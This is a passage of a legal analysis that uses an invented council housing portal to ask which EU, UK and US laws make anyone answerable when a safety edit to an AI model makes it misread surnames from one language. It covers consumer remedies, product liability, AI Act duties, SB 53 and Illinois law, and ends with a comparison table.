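What counts as minor is more open to dispute. Article 19 refers to the effect on "the consumer", and for the choir member the loss is serious. But the recitals call for an objective assessment based on the purpose of the service and what is normal for similar services. A developer could argue that a 0.4-point fall in overall accuracy is minor by that standard. The article's wording seems to favour the choir member, because the right to leave would be of little use if it depended on how well the service worked for others.

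If the developer makes the edit without telling consumers, it breaks the condition on informing them. The choir member can then use the ordinary remedies, provided the service no longer meets the contract or falls below what consumers can reasonably expect. A developer that advertises its support for language A raises the standard it must meet. The choir member must provide evidence of the fault but, as in *Essop*, need not show that an edit caused it.

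The first remedy is a repair within a reasonable time, unless a repair is impossible or would cost too much. If there is no repair, the consumer can have the price reduced in proportion to the lost value. If the chatbot was worth 20 percent less to the choir member for three months, the refund would be €12. A refund that small is hardly worth a lawsuit, but consumer organisations can also take action where national law allows.

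Free users have the same right to a repair if the developer uses their data for other purposes, such as marketing. They can end the contract even over a minor fault, because there is no price to reduce, but they could stop using a free chatbot anyway.

If the choir member had bought an app that another company built on the model, that company would have to provide the remedy. It could then try to recover the cost from the developer under national law. The directive also leaves it to national law whether consumers can claim compensation for their losses or sue firms earlier in the chain, according to *Digital content and services*, a guide from the consumer advice centre ECC Finland.

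### Product liability covers injuries, not a lost place in the queue

Under the EU's new Directive 2024/2853, manufacturers are liable without fault for defective products. The rules cover software and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The news site ifun.de reports that German law will cover apps and AI systems from that date (Nicolas (2026), *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late, as its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky (2026), *Neue Produkthaftung*).

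The applicants can't use the directive, because the text published by the Council of the EU limits compensation to the following kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A lost place in a queue is none of these. The recitals add that pure economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The misread surnames arguably corrupt the council's records, but the council uses those records professionally, and it couldn't claim in any case because only natural persons can.

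The directive also defines a defect as a lack of safety, not a lack of fitness for use, so a model isn't defective just because it is bad at reading names. A claimant also can't win merely by showing that version 4.1 was better, since a product isn't defective just because a better one is or was on the market.

The same edit could lead to liability elsewhere. Suppose a clinic uses the model to match patients with their records, the model labels half of a patient's surname as a place, and the patient receives a drug that another patient's record lists as safe. If the drug injures the patient, the maker of the clinic's software could be liable, and so could the developer, as the maker of a defective component. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also seek compensation from its importer or authorised representative.

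The patient would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the claim is plausible, however, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its name tests, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link, provided the patient shows that it is likely.

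Listing language A in the edit record wouldn't protect the developer either, since under the recitals a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that is hard to argue when checking 40 names would reveal the fault.

It is less clear which rules apply if a model was on the market before 9 December and the developer edits it afterwards. A substantial modification made through a software update brings the product under the new rules from the date of the update. Unless other product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. The developer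 would argue that a safety edit reduces risk, but the clinic's patient could answer that confusing two people's records is a new hazard.

Applicants might have gained more from separate rules on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the rules to be brought back. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

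### What the EU's AI Act requires of the developer

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built on it. The developer is the model's provider. The portal's provider is whoever developed it, or had it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. That could be the council or a software company. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the developer keeps the duties for the model, while the system's provider takes on those for the system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act also covers providers outside the EU.

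Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must give technical documents on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. It must also give companies that build on the model documents that help them understand its "capabilities and limitations", and keep both sets up to date. A known failure on language A names would seem to be a limitation it should document. But the FAQ doesn't mention results by language, and the documents for companies go to the portal's provider, not to the applicants. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, encourages them to consider making the information public but doesn't require it.

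Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from these documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risks that could affect the EU as a whole. Developers of systemic-risk models, which include the most powerful ones, must also report serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the portal could be reportable if someone noticed it.

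EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the AI Act rules began on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, anything the original developer does to a model after the main training run counts as work on the same model, never as a new model. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the original developer seems to keep that later deadline if it edits one of them today.

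### When someone else makes the edit

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that hosts an open-weight model and adds its own safety edit becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change is significant. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's summary, describes the main test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

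Hardly any safety edit would come close to the threshold. Suppose the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The computing power needed to train a given model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the threshold would be about 5 trillion tokens. An unlearning run on 10 million tokens uses about 1/500,000 of that, and steering may need no further training at all. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that the threshold may miss exactly these techniques, because they can change a model's behaviour substantially with almost no computing power.

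The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a court could consider how much the edit changed the model's capabilities rather than how much computing power it used. If the court treated the host as a provider, the host would have to document only its own modification, which is the part the council needs. Otherwise, the host would have no duty under these rules to document the edit, and the original developer would know nothing about it.

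### The postponed duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's stricter rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and the recitals give housing assistance as an example. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data, and many public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a system.

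The portal might be exempt. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and the recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is very close to extracting a name from a form. But the exemption covers only systems that don't materially influence decisions, and an applicant whose name is misread loses a place in the queue. Both readings seem reasonable.

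These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the question isn't urgent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the difficulties to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The same amendment makes it easier to test for losses like the portal's. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to providers of other systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. Its recitals mention biased tools that could keep certain groups from public services. A council that needs to compare rejection rates by ethnic origin can therefore no longer assume that data protection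 law forbids it.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that lists the languages the model supports and a way to contact the developer. The law doesn't require them to test the model in those languages or publish results for each.

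SB 53 also requires larger developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the invented example, the portal's failures cost $10 million a year and injure nobody. A developer therefore has a reason under SB 53 to describe the danger that prompted the edit, but not the applicants' losses. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties when a developer breaks these publication rules.

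Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, in decisions such as hiring. This law could apply if an employer's software misread names from language A on job applications, but it doesn't cover housing.

### The portal case, law by law

| Law | Who must answer | To whom | For what | Gap left in the portal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
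| UK Equality Act | The council | Applicants | A practice that disadvantages an ethnic group without justification | Reaches the developer only if it knowingly helped |
| EU Race Equality Directive | The council | Applicants | Much the same | A surname alone may not prove ethnic origin |
| US Fair Housing Act | The housing body, perhaps its supplier | Applicants | Disparate impact in housing | Supplier of a general model may be too remote |
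| UK and EU data protection law | The council | Applicants | Inaccurate personal data | A corrected name doesn't restore the place |
| Digital Content Directive | Whoever sells the service to consumers | Consumers, including some free users | Harmful changes and substandard service | Covers neither the council nor the applicants |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components | Injured people | Injury, damaged property, lost private data | Excludes loss of service and discrimination |
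| EU AI Act, model duties | The developer | The AI Office and companies building on the model | Documentation, and systemic risks for the largest models | Applicants receive nothing, and small edits by others may escape |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The portal's provider and the council | Regulators | Checks for bias and effects on rights | Not until December 2027, and the portal may be exempt |
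| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The public and the attorney general | Reports on models and catastrophic risks | No results by language |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Employers | Workers and job applicants | Discriminatory use of AI | Doesn't cover housing |
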